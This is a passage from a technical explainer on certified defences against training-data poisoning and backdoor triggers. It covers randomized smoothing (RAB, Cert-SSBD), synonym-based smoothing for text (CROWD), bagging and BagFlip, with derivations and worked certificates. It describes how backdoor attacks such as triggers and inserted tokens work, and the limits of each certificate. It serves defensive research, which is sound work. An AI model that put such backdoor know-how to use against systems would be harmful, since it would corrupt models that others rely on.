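√(‖Ω‖² + ‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < R.

The trigger in the test input now counts towards the total. In the example with σ = 1, the six unit changes would cover five poisoned images and one triggered test image. If the trigger in the test image had size 2, the total would allow only two poisoned images.

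The algorithm uses a corollary of this theorem, which gives the guarantee with the trigger on both sides. In the corollary, only the training features have random noise, since the stored vector counts as part of the model. Without random noise on the test input, an observer could detect any change to it with certainty. Then β* is zero and the general condition cannot hold, as Weber and colleagues show for any attack that moves the data outside the range of the noise. Saxena and colleagues' description therefore fits RAB as Weber and colleagues ran it, while Rose and Oprea's version corresponds to the general theorem. Anyone who uses RAB as a baseline for joint attacks has to add independent noise to the test input and count the test-time trigger against the certified radius.

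### An exact version for nearest neighbours

Training N neural networks takes a lot of compute, and sampling error limits the radius even when all of them agree. Weber and colleagues avoid both problems for one simple kind of classifier, K-nearest neighbours. It returns the most common label among the K training examples closest to the test input, so it needs no training in the usual sense.

Noise on the training examples makes their distances from the test input random. Weber and colleagues round each distance to one of L levels, which makes it easy to calculate the probability that a given example lands on each level. Because the noise on different examples is independent, these probabilities can be multiplied. For K = 1, ignoring ties, the probability that example i is the nearest is the sum, over all levels, of the probability that i is at that level times the probability that every other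 example is farther away. Summing this over all examples with the same label gives that label's exact vote share.

For larger K, the algorithm also tracks how many of the K neighbours have each label. For each possible tally, it considers every choice of the K-th nearest example and its level, and adds up the probabilities. With C classes and n training examples, the running time grows in proportion to K^(2+C)·n²·L·C. For K = 1, a faster version's running time grows linearly with n.

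The result needs no confidence interval, so the certificate is deterministic and the vote share can exceed 0.993. The drawback is that nearest neighbours work poorly on raw images. With K = 3, they certified less than 2% of the triggered test images that had fooled an undefended classifier. They did far better on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 e-mails described by 57 numbers each, where they classified 98.4% of clean e-mails correctly and certified between 33% and 42% of successfully attacked e-mails, depending on the trigger.

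### What RAB certified in its first experiments

Weber and colleagues tested neural networks on MNIST, ImageNette and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on a small part of each dataset. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 this was 0.1% of the training data, or about 60 and 50 images. They trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette, with σ = 0.5 on MNIST and 0.2 on the other two.

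The attacker used a one-pixel pattern, a four-pixel pattern or a faint random pattern over the whole image, each with a size of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the one-pixel pattern changes a pixel by a tenth of its range. The whole-image pattern, if spread evenly over an MNIST image, changes each pixel by less than one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

The table gives the range over the three triggers. The last three columns include only triggered test images that fooled an undefended model, so that model scores 0% on them. Activation clustering, a defence without proofs, looks for suspicious training examples and removes them.

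| Dataset | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, RAB | Attacked images RAB classified correctly | Attacked images RAB certified | Attacked images classified correctly after activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93% | 93% | 40–41% | 23–24% | 57–64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59–61% | 57% | 43% | 24–25% | 27–31% |
| ImageNette | 93–95% | 92% | 30–39% | 9–16% | 45–54% |

RAB reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, and the certified shares were well above zero. But the faint trigger and the tiny training sets both make certification easier. With σ = 0.5 and a unanimous vote, the radius is about 1.23, enough to cover a change of size 0.1 to all 60 MNIST images. If the attacker changed a pixel by its full range, the same radius would cover only one image. On CIFAR-10, where σ = 0.2, the radius is smaller and would not cover any.

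### Cert-SSBD: a separate noise level for each example

A single noise level is a compromise, because an image close to the boundary between two classes tolerates little noise before the models disagree, while an image far from it could take more and have a larger radius. In *Cert-SSBD*, a defence also known as Cert-SSB, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much images differ. They planted a one-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10 and took 2,000 triggered test images that the model assigned to the attacker's class. Most lay within 0.3 of the class boundary, but a considerable number lay farther away. In another test, they took an RAB model trained with σ = 1 and varied only the noise on the test image. One MNIST image reached its largest radius, about 1.5, at a noise level of 0.8, and another reached its largest, about 1.3, at a noise level near 0.9.

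Cert-SSBD starts every example at the same noise level σ₀, then adjusts each level by gradient ascent on an estimate of the radius R. The defender adds noise to each training example at its own level and trains an ensemble on the noisy copies. A test input also gets its own level σₓ, which scales the vector stored with each model and replaces σ in the usual formula for the radius.

Qiao and colleagues recognize that existing proofs assume the same noise level for all inputs. With different levels, two nearby test inputs could have certified regions that overlap but carry different labels, and the two certificates could not both be valid. To prevent this, the defender stores every certified input with its label and region, and checks each new input against the list. If a new input lies inside a stored region with a different label, the defender gives it the stored label and trims its region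 to fit. If it lies outside such a region but its own region overlaps it, the defender shrinks the new region until the two no longer overlap. A prediction can therefore depend on which inputs came earlier, although Qiao and colleagues found no such conflicts in their experiments.

The list keeps the regions around test inputs consistent. It does not settle whether the radius is valid for changes to the training set, which is what the theorem is about. The theorem assumes one noise level, σₓ, for the test input and all the training examples, whereas the algorithm trains with a different level σᵢ for each example. Repeating the Gaussian argument with fixed but different levels gives

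√(‖δ₁‖²/σ₁² + … + ‖δₙ‖²/σₙ²) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

An attacker can poison the examples with the least noise, so a safe radius would have to use the smallest σᵢ rather than σₓ. Four example images in the paper have noise levels between 0.236 and 0.311. If a test image has the highest of these levels, the attacker poisons training images with the lowest, and all 200 models agree, Cert-SSBD's formula gives a radius of about 0.57, but the Gaussian argument supports only 0.43. The defender also calculates the noise levels from data that the attacker may already have changed, so an attack could alter the noise too.

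This mismatch matters more because Qiao and colleagues take only one ascent step during training, with a learning rate of 0.0001, but 100 steps at test time. The training noise therefore probably stays very close to σ₀. Most of the increase in the radius must then come from raising the noise on the test input, which does nothing to hide changes in the training set.

With that reservation, Cert-SSBD's reported radii are larger than RAB's in most tests. On ImageNette with a one-pixel trigger, Cert-SSBD classified 26.7% of triggered images correctly with a radius of at least 0.75, compared with 20.3% for RAB. At radius 1.0, the figures were 16.6% and 8.2%. On CIFAR-10, RAB did better at radius 1.0, with 8.4% to Cert-SSBD's 3.5%.

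The MNIST scores are harder to interpret. Against an attacker who wants every triggered image classified as 0, both defences score about 46% at nearly every radius up to 1.25 for the one-pixel, four-pixel and whole-image triggers. These scores are consistent with a test on only the digits 0 and 1. The MNIST test set has 980 zeros and 1,135 ones, so a model that labelled every triggered image 0 would score 46.34% on these digits, a figure that appears several times in the results. If this happened, the backdoor worked almost perfectly, and the certified correct predictions are the images that really were zeros.

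### CROWD: replacing words with synonyms

Gaussian noise can't be added to words, so *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) uses random synonyms instead. For each word, it compiles a list of candidates whose embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) are similar to the word's. It then randomly swaps words for their candidates in both the training sentences and the test sentence, and may change any number of words in a sentence.

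Safer, an earlier method that certifies against word substitutions in the test input, chooses among synonyms with equal probability. Sun and colleagues wanted the choice to reflect how similar the words are. They fit a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1, to the mean and variance of the similarity scores. For example, a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.01 give parameters 14 and 6. They then draw a value from this distribution for each candidate and choose the candidate with the highest value. However, if the values are independent draws from the same distribution, as the description suggests, each candidate is equally likely to be chosen, just as in Safer.

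For the guarantee, Sun and colleagues restate RAB's general theorem with synonym noise. The prediction is safe if the two β* values sum to more than 1. They do not work out β* for their noise, so they have no formula for turning vote shares into a number of words or poisoned sentences.

The attacks in Sun and colleagues' experiments also fall outside what the theorem can certify. One inserts meaningless tokens such as "cf" into sentences. Swapping words for synonyms never adds or removes a word, so a randomized version of the sentence with the token can never match a randomized version of the sentence without it. An observer could always tell the two apart, so β* is zero and the condition fails. The same applies to an attack that inserts a whole sentence. The "certified accuracy" they report for these attacks is therefore better understood as a measured result than as a proven guarantee.

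CROWD's experimental results are good. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, an attacker who put meaningless tokens into 10% of the training sentences succeeded every time against an undefended model. CROWD reduced the success rate to 6.1%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 91.1% to 90.8%. It lost more accuracy on OffensEval, a set of posts labelled for offensive language. When the attacker inserted a sentence into 1% of the posts, CROWD's accuracy on clean posts was 66.4%, compared with 86.0% for the undefended model, and the attack still succeeded a third of the time.

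Across three datasets and four attacks, the reported certified accuracy ranged from 65.5% to 89.3%. For the token attack on SST-2 at 10% poisoning, the paper gives 88.6% in one table and 82.9% in another. Even the lower figure is above Safer's 76.0% in the same comparison.

To account for inserted words, *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* uses the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring symbols. The method searches for the parts of a text most vulnerable to attack and concentrates the random changes there. It also adds noise to the finished model's parameters rather than to the training data, so a defender can use it on a language model whose poisoned pretraining data they cannot access.

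## Training on random subsamples: what bagging certifies

FeatFlip and RAB train every model on the whole training set, including the poisoned examples. A defender can instead train each model on so few examples that most models' training sets contain no poisoned ones. Bagging (bootstrap aggregating) does this. Leo Breiman introduced it in 1996 as a general method for combining many models into one classifier, and Biggio and colleagues used it against poisoning in 2011, without a proof. Jia, Cao and Gong derived the first certificate for it in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020; published at AAAI 2021).

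The defender draws k examples at random from the n training examples, with replacement, and trains a model on this "bag". After N repetitions, the models vote on each test input. The defender alters the training data only through this random choice of examples, without adding noise to features or labels.

### The chance of a clean bag

Suppose the attacker replaces r of the n training examples. Each draw picks an untouched example with probability 1 − r/n. The k draws are independent, so the whole bag is clean with probability

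q = (1 − r/n)ᵏ.

For MNIST, with n = 60,000 and k = 100, replacing 100 images leaves about 85% of the bags clean.

Now imagine drawing two bags using the same k random positions, one from the clean training set and one from the attacked set. If the attacker has left all those positions alone, the two bags are identical and so are the models' answers. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − q of the votes. If the winning label has a share p on clean data and the runner-up has p′, the winner keeps at least p − (1 − q) and the runner-up rises to at most p′ + (1 − q). The prediction is safe if

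p − p′ > 2·(1 − q).

When all the other votes go to a single rival, p′ is 1 − p and the condition becomes p > 1.5 − q. With 100 replaced images, the winner needs a vote share of just over 65%. Solving the general condition for r gives the certified radius, which is the largest whole number below

n · (1 − (1 − (p − p′)/2)^(1/k)).

The Neyman–Pearson argument leads to the same bound. A bag that includes an original example that the attacker replaced can occur only with clean data, so its likelihood ratio is infinite. A bag of untouched examples is equally likely with clean or attacked data, and a bag that includes one of the attacker's replacements can occur only with attacked data. The worst base learner puts as many of its winning votes as possible on bags of the first kind, which the attack removes, and gives the rival's label on every bag of the last kind. Jia and colleagues prove that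 such a learner exists, so apart from a negligible rounding term, nobody can certify a larger radius without assumptions about how the base learner works.

### The limit on MNIST

Even if every model agrees, the certificate fails once the probability of drawing a clean bag falls below 0.5, because it must allow for every model trained on a poisoned bag changing its vote. With bags of k = 100 examples, the limit is a poisoned fraction R of about 0.69%, since 0.9931¹⁰⁰ is about 0.5. On MNIST, the certificate therefore covers at most 414 replaced images. For other bag sizes, the limit on R is close to 0.69/k, or an average of about 0.69 poisoned examples per bag.

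Sampling error lowers the limit slightly. Suppose the defender trains 1,000 models and wants 99.9% confidence for all 10,000 test images together. Dividing the permitted error of 0.001 among 10 classes and 10,000 images leaves 10⁻⁸ for each bound. If all 1,000 models predict the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is (10⁻⁸)^(1/1000), or about 0.982. A clean bag must now have a probability above 0.518, which allows 393 replaced images, or 0.66% of the training set. With the same settings, Zhang and colleagues report that bagging's certified accuracy on MNIST drops to zero after R = 0.66.

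The table shows how the radius shrinks as the models disagree, if all the dissenting votes go to one rival.

| Votes for the winner, out of 1,000 | Lower bound on its share | Replaced images covered | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.2% | 393 | 0.66% |
| 950 | 90.1% | about 306 | 0.51% |
| 900 | 83.8% | about 247 | 0.41% |
| 700 | 61.4% | about 73 | 0.12% |

These numbers are far larger than those of the noise-based defences. With 950 of 1,000 votes and σ = 1, RAB certifies against two full-range pixel changes in the entire training set, whereas bagging certifies against arbitrary changes to about 306 images. Bagging also needs fewer models than FeatFlip. With 1,000 models, the certified number of images is already within 21 of the maximum achievable with any number of models.

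If the bag size and the models' level of agreement stay the same, bagging's certified radius grows in proportion to the training set size n. Ten times as many training images then let the defender certify against ten times as many poisoned ones. The number of changes that FeatFlip and RAB certify does not depend on n.

To raise the limit itself, the defender has to use smaller bags. Halving k to 50 doubles the limit to about 1.38%, but each model learns from only 50 images and makes more mistakes. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues found that larger bags gave higher accuracy without poisoning, but certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned examples grew.

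### Inserted and deleted examples

The noise-based certificates cover only changes to existing training examples. Bagging also covers added or removed examples, which matters for datasets collected from the web, where posting new files is often easier than altering someone else's.

If the attacker inserts r examples, all the original ones are still there, but they make up a smaller part of the training set. The condition becomes

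(1 + r/n)ᵏ − 1 < p − p′.

If the attacker deletes r examples, some of the winner's votes may disappear, but there are no new examples to win votes for the rival. The condition is then easier to meet:

1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ < p − p′.

When the vote is unanimous in the MNIST example, the certificate covers 393 replaced images, 406 inserted ones or 1,953 deleted ones. Replacement does the most damage because it combines a deletion with an insertion but counts as one poisoned example.

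An attacker may also mix the three. Let n′ be the size of the training set after the attack, which can be anything from n − r to n + r. At least m = max(n, n′) − r of the original examples are then still in it, and the prediction is safe if, for every possible n′,

(n′/n)ᵏ − 2·(m/n)ᵏ + 1 < p − p′.

In the MNIST example, the left-hand side is largest at n′ = n for every r that the defender could plausibly certify. The radius of 393 therefore holds for any mixture of replacements, insertions and deletions. This is consistent with the experiments of Jia and colleagues, in which the curves for replacement alone and for arbitrary mixtures coincide.

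### What Jia and colleagues measured

With k = 100 and 1,000 models, Jia and colleagues correctly classified 91.1% of the MNIST test images with a certificate against 100 poisoned training images (R of about 0.17%). For an image to count towards this figure, its correct label must get roughly 740 of the 1,000 votes if all the others go to one rival label, and somewhat fewer if they are spread over several.

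CIFAR-10 is harder because a model needs more examples to learn anything useful from colour photographs. The default bag size there was 500, which caps the radius at 69 of the 50,000 training images even for a perfect vote. Jia and colleagues got much better results, with a bag size of only 100, by taking features from Inception-v3, a network that others had trained on ImageNet, and training only a small classifier on each bag. However, they had to assume that nobody had poisoned the pretrained network. All the models share it, so a backdoor in it would affect every vote, whichever bags were drawn.

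They also compared bagging with two earlier defences on the 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7. With k = 50, bagging reached a certified accuracy of 96.95% at 50 poisoned images. FeatFlip scored zero, as did a 2019 method by Ma, Zhu and Hsu that trains models with differential privacy.

FeatFlip scored zero partly because the comparison counts whole poisoned images. The attacker could change all 784 pixels and the label of each image, so FeatFlip had to withstand 785 flips to be certified against one poisoned image. The noise in this test flipped each entry with probability 0.3, and at that level even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models certifies only seven flips. The comparison shows that bagging is much better against an attacker who can rewrite whole images, but it does not test small triggers, for which feature flipping is better suited.

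Later work changed how the defender fills the bags. In ordinary bagging, the number of bags that contain a particular training example is random. On MNIST, with 1,000 bags of 100 images, each image appears in 1.7 bags on average, but some appear in several and others in none. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes "hash bagging", which assigns examples to bags by their hash values, so that altering one example can affect only a limited number of bags. Other defences divide the training set into fixed parts instead of drawing examples at random.

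### The test input and the single pixel

Bagging leaves the test input unchanged, so its certificate does not cover backdoor attacks as defined earlier. A poisoned training image affects only the models whose bags contain it, but a trigger in the test input reaches all 1,000 models. Even if the training set is clean and the vote is unanimous, the certificate does not rule out that changing one pixel of the test image would change every model's prediction. Rose and Oprea therefore list bagging with a budget of zero for changes to the test input.

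As with RAB, the defender can calculate a certificate for an input that contains a trigger, but that certificate covers only the effect of the poisoned training examples, not the effect of the trigger.

The certificate also doesn't depend on how much the attacker changed each image. Suppose the attacker poisons 1% of the MNIST training set by altering one pixel in each of 600 images. With k = 100, only 37% of the bags are clean, so bagging certifies nothing. Yet 92% of the bags contain at most two altered images, and therefore at most two altered pixels out of 78,400, which would probably make no difference to an ordinary neural network. The certificate still assumes that the attacker controls the prediction from every bag with an altered pixel, just as if the attacker had replaced the whole image, an assumption Rose and Oprea call pessimistic.

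Bagging leaves the examples in each bag exactly as they are. An image with an altered pixel therefore could not have come from the clean training set, and the worst-case learner can use that single pixel to change its answer. This is why knowing that the trigger is small doesn't help the defender. With random flips, an altered pixel would no longer prove that the image had been changed by the attacker, because a noisy copy of the clean image could have the same pixel value. FeatFlip's flips could not hide 600 altered pixels at once, but they can hide one or two, and most bags in this example contain no more than that.

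## BagFlip: how subsampling and flipping are combined and certified

BagFlip trains each model on a small random bag, as bagging does, and flips some of the bag's features at random, as FeatFlip does. It also flips features of the test input, so its certificate covers backdoor attacks as well as trigger-less ones. The combined randomness has far too many possible outcomes to list, so Zhang and colleagues had to solve a counting problem to compute the certificate.

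### How BagFlip produces a prediction

The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Draw k examples at random from the n training examples, with replacement.
2. Flip the features of each drawn example at random, as in FeatFlip. Each feature keeps its value with probability ρ and takes each of its K other possible values with probability γ.
3. Train a model on the result.
4. Flip the features of the test input in the same way and classify the noisy input with the model.
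5. Repeat these steps N times and return the label with the most votes.

If an example enters the bag twice, each copy gets its own noise. With ρ = 1 there is no noise, and the procedure is ordinary bagging. If the defender used the whole training set instead of a bag, the procedure would be FeatFlip.

Each feature must have a limited number of possible values, so the defender first rounds numerical features. Zhang and colleagues reduce MNIST pixels to black or white and round the colour values of CIFAR-10 photographs to four levels. Because each feature is rounded separately, changing s features before rounding changes at most s features afterwards, so a certificate for the rounded data also holds for the original data.

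The four-outcome example used earlier to explain the Neyman–Pearson bound matches BagFlip on a training set of two one-pixel images, with k = 1, ρ = 0.8 and no noise on the test input. Each image enters the bag with probability 0.5 and keeps its pixel value with probability 0.8, so the four outcomes have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. If the attacker flips the pixel of the second image, the two outcomes for that image swap probabilities, and the other two probabilities stay the same.

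### The attacks it covers

Zhang and colleagues define three kinds of change that an attacker may make, and the defender chooses the noise to match.

| Attack | Changes to each poisoned training example | Changes to the test input | What the defender flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fₛ | Up to s features | Up to s features | Features |
| FLₛ | Up to s changes to features and label together | Up to s features | Features and training labels |
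| L | The label | None | Training labels |

Fₛ and FLₛ each have a backdoor version and a trigger-less version. In the trigger-less version, the attacker does not modify the test input, so the defender adds no noise to it. L has only a trigger-less version.

Zhang and colleagues describe FLₛ as changing "up to s features and the label", but their formula counts a changed label as one of the s changes. Under FL₁ the attacker can therefore change one feature or the label of a training example, but not both. Even the smallest BadNets attack, which marks one pixel and relabels the image, makes two changes and so requires FL₂.

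All three definitions assume that the attacker alters examples already in the training set. Bagging's certificate also covers inserted and deleted examples, but BagFlip's doesn't.

### Why subsampling and noise work together

When an attacker changes one pixel in each of 600 MNIST training images (1% of the training set), a bag of 100 images contains only one altered pixel on average, and random flips can mask it. BagFlip's certificate can therefore use part of the vote from bags that bagging alone would have to discount entirely.

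Rose and Oprea describe this as a choice between using small bags to try to leave out the poisoned examples and adding noise so that any that get in cause less harm. Small bags give each model less to learn from, however, and noise corrupts what it learns from. If the attacker can change a lot in each example, the noise needed to hide the changes ruins the models' accuracy, and Rose and Oprea conclude that plain bagging is then better.

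Subsampling does not protect against a trigger in the test input, so BagFlip relies on noise alone there, which limits the size of trigger it can certify against. With ρ = 0.8 and 1,000 models voting on all 10,000 black-and-white MNIST test images, even a unanimous vote cannot certify an image against a three-pixel trigger.

### Grouping the outcomes

Computing the Neyman–Pearson bound requires the probability of every outcome under both clean and attacked data. In BagFlip, an outcome is the k positions drawn from the training set, the noisy examples at those positions and the noisy test input. For black-and-white MNIST images and k = 100, there are 60,000¹⁰⁰ ways to draw the bag and 2⁷⁹¹⁸⁴ ways to set the pixels in the bag and the test image, so the total number of outcomes has more than 24,000 digits.

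The defender needs to examine only one attack for each r. The worst attack uses its full budget, with s changes to each of exactly r training examples and to the test input. Under Fₛ, all such attacks are equivalent for the certificate, whichever examples, features and new values the attacker chooses, because the noise affects every feature and value in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues then sort the outcomes into groups by two numbers. The number c counts the poisoned examples in the bag, with repeats. The number t measures whether the noisy data look more like the clean data or the attacked data. To find t, let Δ be the number of features in the bag and the test input that differ from their clean values, and let Δ̃ be the number that differ from their values after the attack. Then

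t = Δ − Δ̃.

A positive t means the noisy data are closer to the attacked version. Features the attacker has not altered add equally to Δ and Δ̃, so only altered features affect t.

Let d be the number of features in one example. The bag and the test input together have (k + 1)·d features. With clean data, an outcome has probability

(1/nᵏ) · ρ^((k+1)d − Δ) · γ^Δ,

because Δ features have changed to one particular other value and the rest have stayed the same. With attacked data, the formula is the same except that Δ̃ replaces Δ. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio

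η = (γ/ρ)^t.

All outcomes in a group therefore have the same ratio, as the Neyman–Pearson bound requires. The ratio does not depend on c, but tracking c makes the probability of each group much easier to calculate. The number of groups grows in proportion to k²·d and is at most about 8 million for MNIST with k = 100.

### Calculating the probability of a group

The probability that a bag contains exactly c poisoned examples follows the binomial distribution. With clean data, the probability of the group with numbers c and t is

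Binom(c; k, r/n) · T(c, t),

where Binom(c; k, r/n) is the chance of c successes in k independent draws with success probability r/n. T(c, t) is the chance that the noise produces the difference t when c of the drawn examples are ones that the attacker would poison. Dividing the group's clean probability by η gives its probability with attacked data.

Calculating T(c, t) directly would mean listing every way in which c examples and the test input could add up to t, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the bag size. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding one poisoned example at a time:

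T(c, t) = Σ T(c − 1, t − t₁) · T(0, t₁), summed over all t₁.

The starting values T(0, t) describe the test input alone. A poisoned example has the same number of altered features as the test input and the same noise, so its contribution t₁ has the same distribution. The total is t when the test input and the first c − 1 poisoned examples contribute t − t₁ and the c-th poisoned example contributes t₁. Clean examples in the bag contribute nothing.

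In an example with binary features, s = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the attacker alters one pixel of the test input. Noise on the clean image leaves this pixel at its clean value with probability 0.8 (t = −1) and flips it to the attacker's value with probability 0.2 (t = 1). The recurrence then gives the following probabilities.

| Poisoned examples in the bag | t = −3 | t = −2 | t = −1 | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
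|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.8 | | 0.2 | | |
| 1 | | 0.64 | | 0.32 | | 0.04 | |
| 2 | 0.512 | | 0.384 | | 0.096 | | 0.008 |

With more than two values per feature, an altered feature can also end up with a third value that is neither the clean one nor the attacker's. Zhang and colleagues handle this with a count from Lee and colleagues. Let L(u, v; s, d) be the number of noisy versions of an example that differ from the clean example in u features and from the attacked one in v, when these two differ from each other in s of their d features. The starting values are then

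T(0, t) = Σ L(u, u − t; s, d) · γᵘ · ρ^(d−u), summed over all u.

To calculate L, suppose that the noise has changed i of the d − s unaltered features, and that j of the s altered features show a third value. Each of the i features has K possible new values, and each of the j features has K − 1. Of the other altered features, u − i − j must show the attacker's value. Multiplying the number of choices gives

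Kⁱ · C(d − s, i) · (K − 1)ʲ · C(s, j) · C(s − j, u − i − j),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. L is the sum of this product over all possible i, with j = u + v − 2i − s.

The computation takes O(d³ + k²d²) steps, where the first term comes from computing all the values of L and the second from the recurrence. Unlike FeatFlip's, this running time does not depend on the size of the training set. Much of the work is unnecessary because t always lies between −(c + 1)·s and (c + 1)·s. Rose and Oprea's 2026 method avoids the dependence on d.

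### A certificate for 1% poisoning

In the attack on 600 MNIST images, suppose the attacker also changes one pixel of the test image, and the defender uses k = 100 and ρ = 0.8. Adding up the groups with the same t gives the following probabilities.

| t | Likelihood ratio | Probability with clean data | Probability with attacked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 or less | 256 or more | 3.2% | 0.01% |
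| −3 | 64 | 10.1% | 0.16% |
| −2 | 16 | 26.2% | 1.6% |
| −1 | 4 | 36.7% | 9.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 9.2% | 36.7% |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1.6% | 26.2% |
| 3 | 1/64 | 0.16% | 10.1% |
| 4 or more | 1/256 or less | 0.01% | 3.2% |

In the worst case, the votes that went to other labels are all at the bottom of the table, where the attack multiplies their weight most. The last three rows make up only 1.8% of the clean votes but 39.5% of the attacked ones. To reach half of the attacked votes, the worst-case learner must take another 10.5% from the row t = 1, which corresponds to 2.6% of the clean votes. The attack can change the prediction only if at least 4.4% of the clean votes went to other labels. The prediction is certified if the lower bound on the winner's share of the clean votes is above 95.6%.

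The next table lists the vote shares from the same calculation for other poisoning fractions. The bagging figures hold for arbitrary changes to each poisoned image, while the BagFlip figures hold for one changed pixel in each.

| Poisoning fraction R | Bagging, trigger-less | BagFlip, trigger-less | BagFlip, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 0.5% | 89.4% | 73.9% | 92.3% |
| 1% | impossible | 89.6% | 95.6% |
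| 2% | impossible | 95.5% | 98.5% |

Against a trigger-less attack at R = 0.5%, noise lowers the required vote share from 89.4% to 73.9%. At R = 1%, bagging certifies nothing even if all the models agree, while BagFlip needs a lower bound of 89.6% on the vote share, which takes just under 950 of 1,000 votes in the MNIST setting. For a backdoor attack at the same R, BagFlip needs about 988 votes. At R = 2%, 1,000 models voting on 10,000 test images cannot certify a prediction against a backdoor attack, because even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only 98.2%.

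These thresholds show only how many votes BagFlip needs. Its models learn from images with a fifth of their pixels flipped, so they agree less often than bagging's models do. BagFlip certifies more images than bagging only if its lower threshold makes up for the lost votes.

As with bagging's certificate, the thresholds for two classes are the lowest possible without further assumptions. Zhang and colleagues note that assumptions about the training algorithm or the data distribution could give larger radii.

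### From the bound to a certified radius

The calculation so far checks one value of r, but the defender needs the largest r that passes, and no simple formula gives it. Since a larger r always makes the condition harder to meet, Zhang and colleagues find the largest one by binary search, which halves the range of possible values with each check. For 60,000 training examples, this takes about 16 checks. The values of T(c, t) do not depend on r, so the defender can reuse them and recalculate only the binomial probabilities for each check.

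The search would still be too slow to run for every test input. But the test input affects the radius only through the number of votes for the winning label and for the runner-up, so the defender can calculate the radius for every possible pair of vote counts in advance and store the results in a table. Certifying a prediction then takes a single lookup. For 1,000 models, the table has about 250,000 entries, or about 500 if there are only two classes.

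The table has to be exact enough to count as a proof, so it can't use ordinary floating-point numbers either. Logarithms would avoid the tiny probabilities, but Lee and colleagues warn that rounding errors could then grow uncontrolled. Zhang and colleagues store each probability as a ratio of two very large whole numbers, which is slower but avoids rounding.

### Ignoring bags with many poisoned examples

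The computation needed for the recurrence grows with the square of the bag size, and bags can contain hundreds or thousands of examples. Most of this computation is for bags that almost never occur. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, the probability that a bag of 100 examples contains more than six poisoned ones is less than 1 in 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ignore every group whose bags contain more than κ poisoned examples. To keep the certificate valid, they assume the worst case, in which the winning label's votes from those groups count towards its share on clean data but disappear under attack. The defender subtracts the clean probability of the ignored groups from the winning label's vote share and applies the Neyman–Pearson bound to the remaining groups.

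In the four-outcome example, the winning label has a clean share of 0.95, and the exact bound on its attacked share is 0.8. Suppose the defender ignores the outcome o₄, which has probability 0.1 with clean data and 0.4 with attacked data. The clean share falls to 0.85. The worst-case learner gets 0.4 of this from o₃, which adds 0.1 to the attacked share, and 0.45 from o₁ and o₂, which add 0.45. The new bound is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. This is still enough for a certificate, but it is much weaker than 0.8 because o₄ has a substantial probability under attack.

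The proof that this shortcut is safe treats the calculation as packing a knapsack. Each group is an item whose volume is its clean probability, and any fraction of an item can be packed. The exact bound is the lowest total attacked probability that can fill a knapsack whose volume is the clean vote share. Removing some items and shrinking the knapsack by their total volume is equivalent to packing those items without counting their attacked probability. This can only lower the minimum total, so the new bound is never higher than the exact one.

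The proof also shows that the bound can fall by at most δ, the total cost of the removed items. This cost is the attacked probability of the ignored groups. Putting the items back fills the original knapsack at a cost of the new bound plus δ. The exact bound is the cost of the cheapest way to fill that knapsack, so it can't be higher than the new bound plus δ. In the example, δ is 0.4 and the bound falls by 0.25.

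For BagFlip, δ is simply the chance that a bag contains more than κ poisoned examples:

δ = 1 − Σ Binom(c; k, r/n), summed over c from 0 to κ.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of k = 150 and a poisoning fraction of 0.5%. With κ = 6, δ is about 0.000012, which barely weakens the bound. The running time of the recurrence then depends on κ instead of k, so the calculation is about (150/6)² = 625 times faster. In the earlier MNIST example with 1% poisoning, κ = 6 gives a δ of about 0.00007 and reduces the number of groups from about 8 million to about 44,000.

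With more than two classes, the defender also needs an upper bound on the runner-up's share and adds δ to it, so the relaxation can reduce the gap between the two labels by up to 2δ. Zhang and colleagues set δ to 0.0001 in all their experiments.

### A quick formula for trigger-less attacks

The exact method gives a radius but does not clearly show what the radius depends on. Zhang and colleagues also derive a simple formula for the trigger-less version of Fₛ with two classes, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

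The k draws are independent, so their divergences add up. A draw makes a difference only if it picks a poisoned example, which happens with probability r/n. Each altered feature in that example then adds (ρ − γ)·ln(ρ/γ). The total divergence between the bags from clean data and those from attacked data is therefore at most

k · (r/n) · s · (ρ − γ) · ln(ρ/γ).

An existing result for smoothed classifiers guarantees the prediction if the divergence is below −½·ln(4p(1 − p)), where p is the winning label's vote share. Solving for r gives

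r < n · (−ln(4p(1 − p))) / (2k · s · (ρ − γ) · ln(ρ/γ)).

For n = 60,000, k = 100, s = 1, ρ = 0.8, binary features and a vote share of 0.98, the numerator is 60,000 × 2.546 and the denominator is 200 × 0.6 × 1.386, so the formula certifies 918 poisoned examples, or about 1.5% of the training set. The exact method certifies about 1,560, or 2.6%.

In the formula, as in bagging, the radius is proportional to the size of the training set and inversely proportional to the bag size. It is also inversely proportional to s, the number of features the attacker may change, which makes the formula too pessimistic as s grows. For s = 3 it certifies only 306 examples, while bagging's formula certifies 391 for the same vote share and bag size, whatever the attacker changes in each example. Bagging's certificate also holds for BagFlip against trigger-less attacks, because the noise can be treated as part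 of the base learner.

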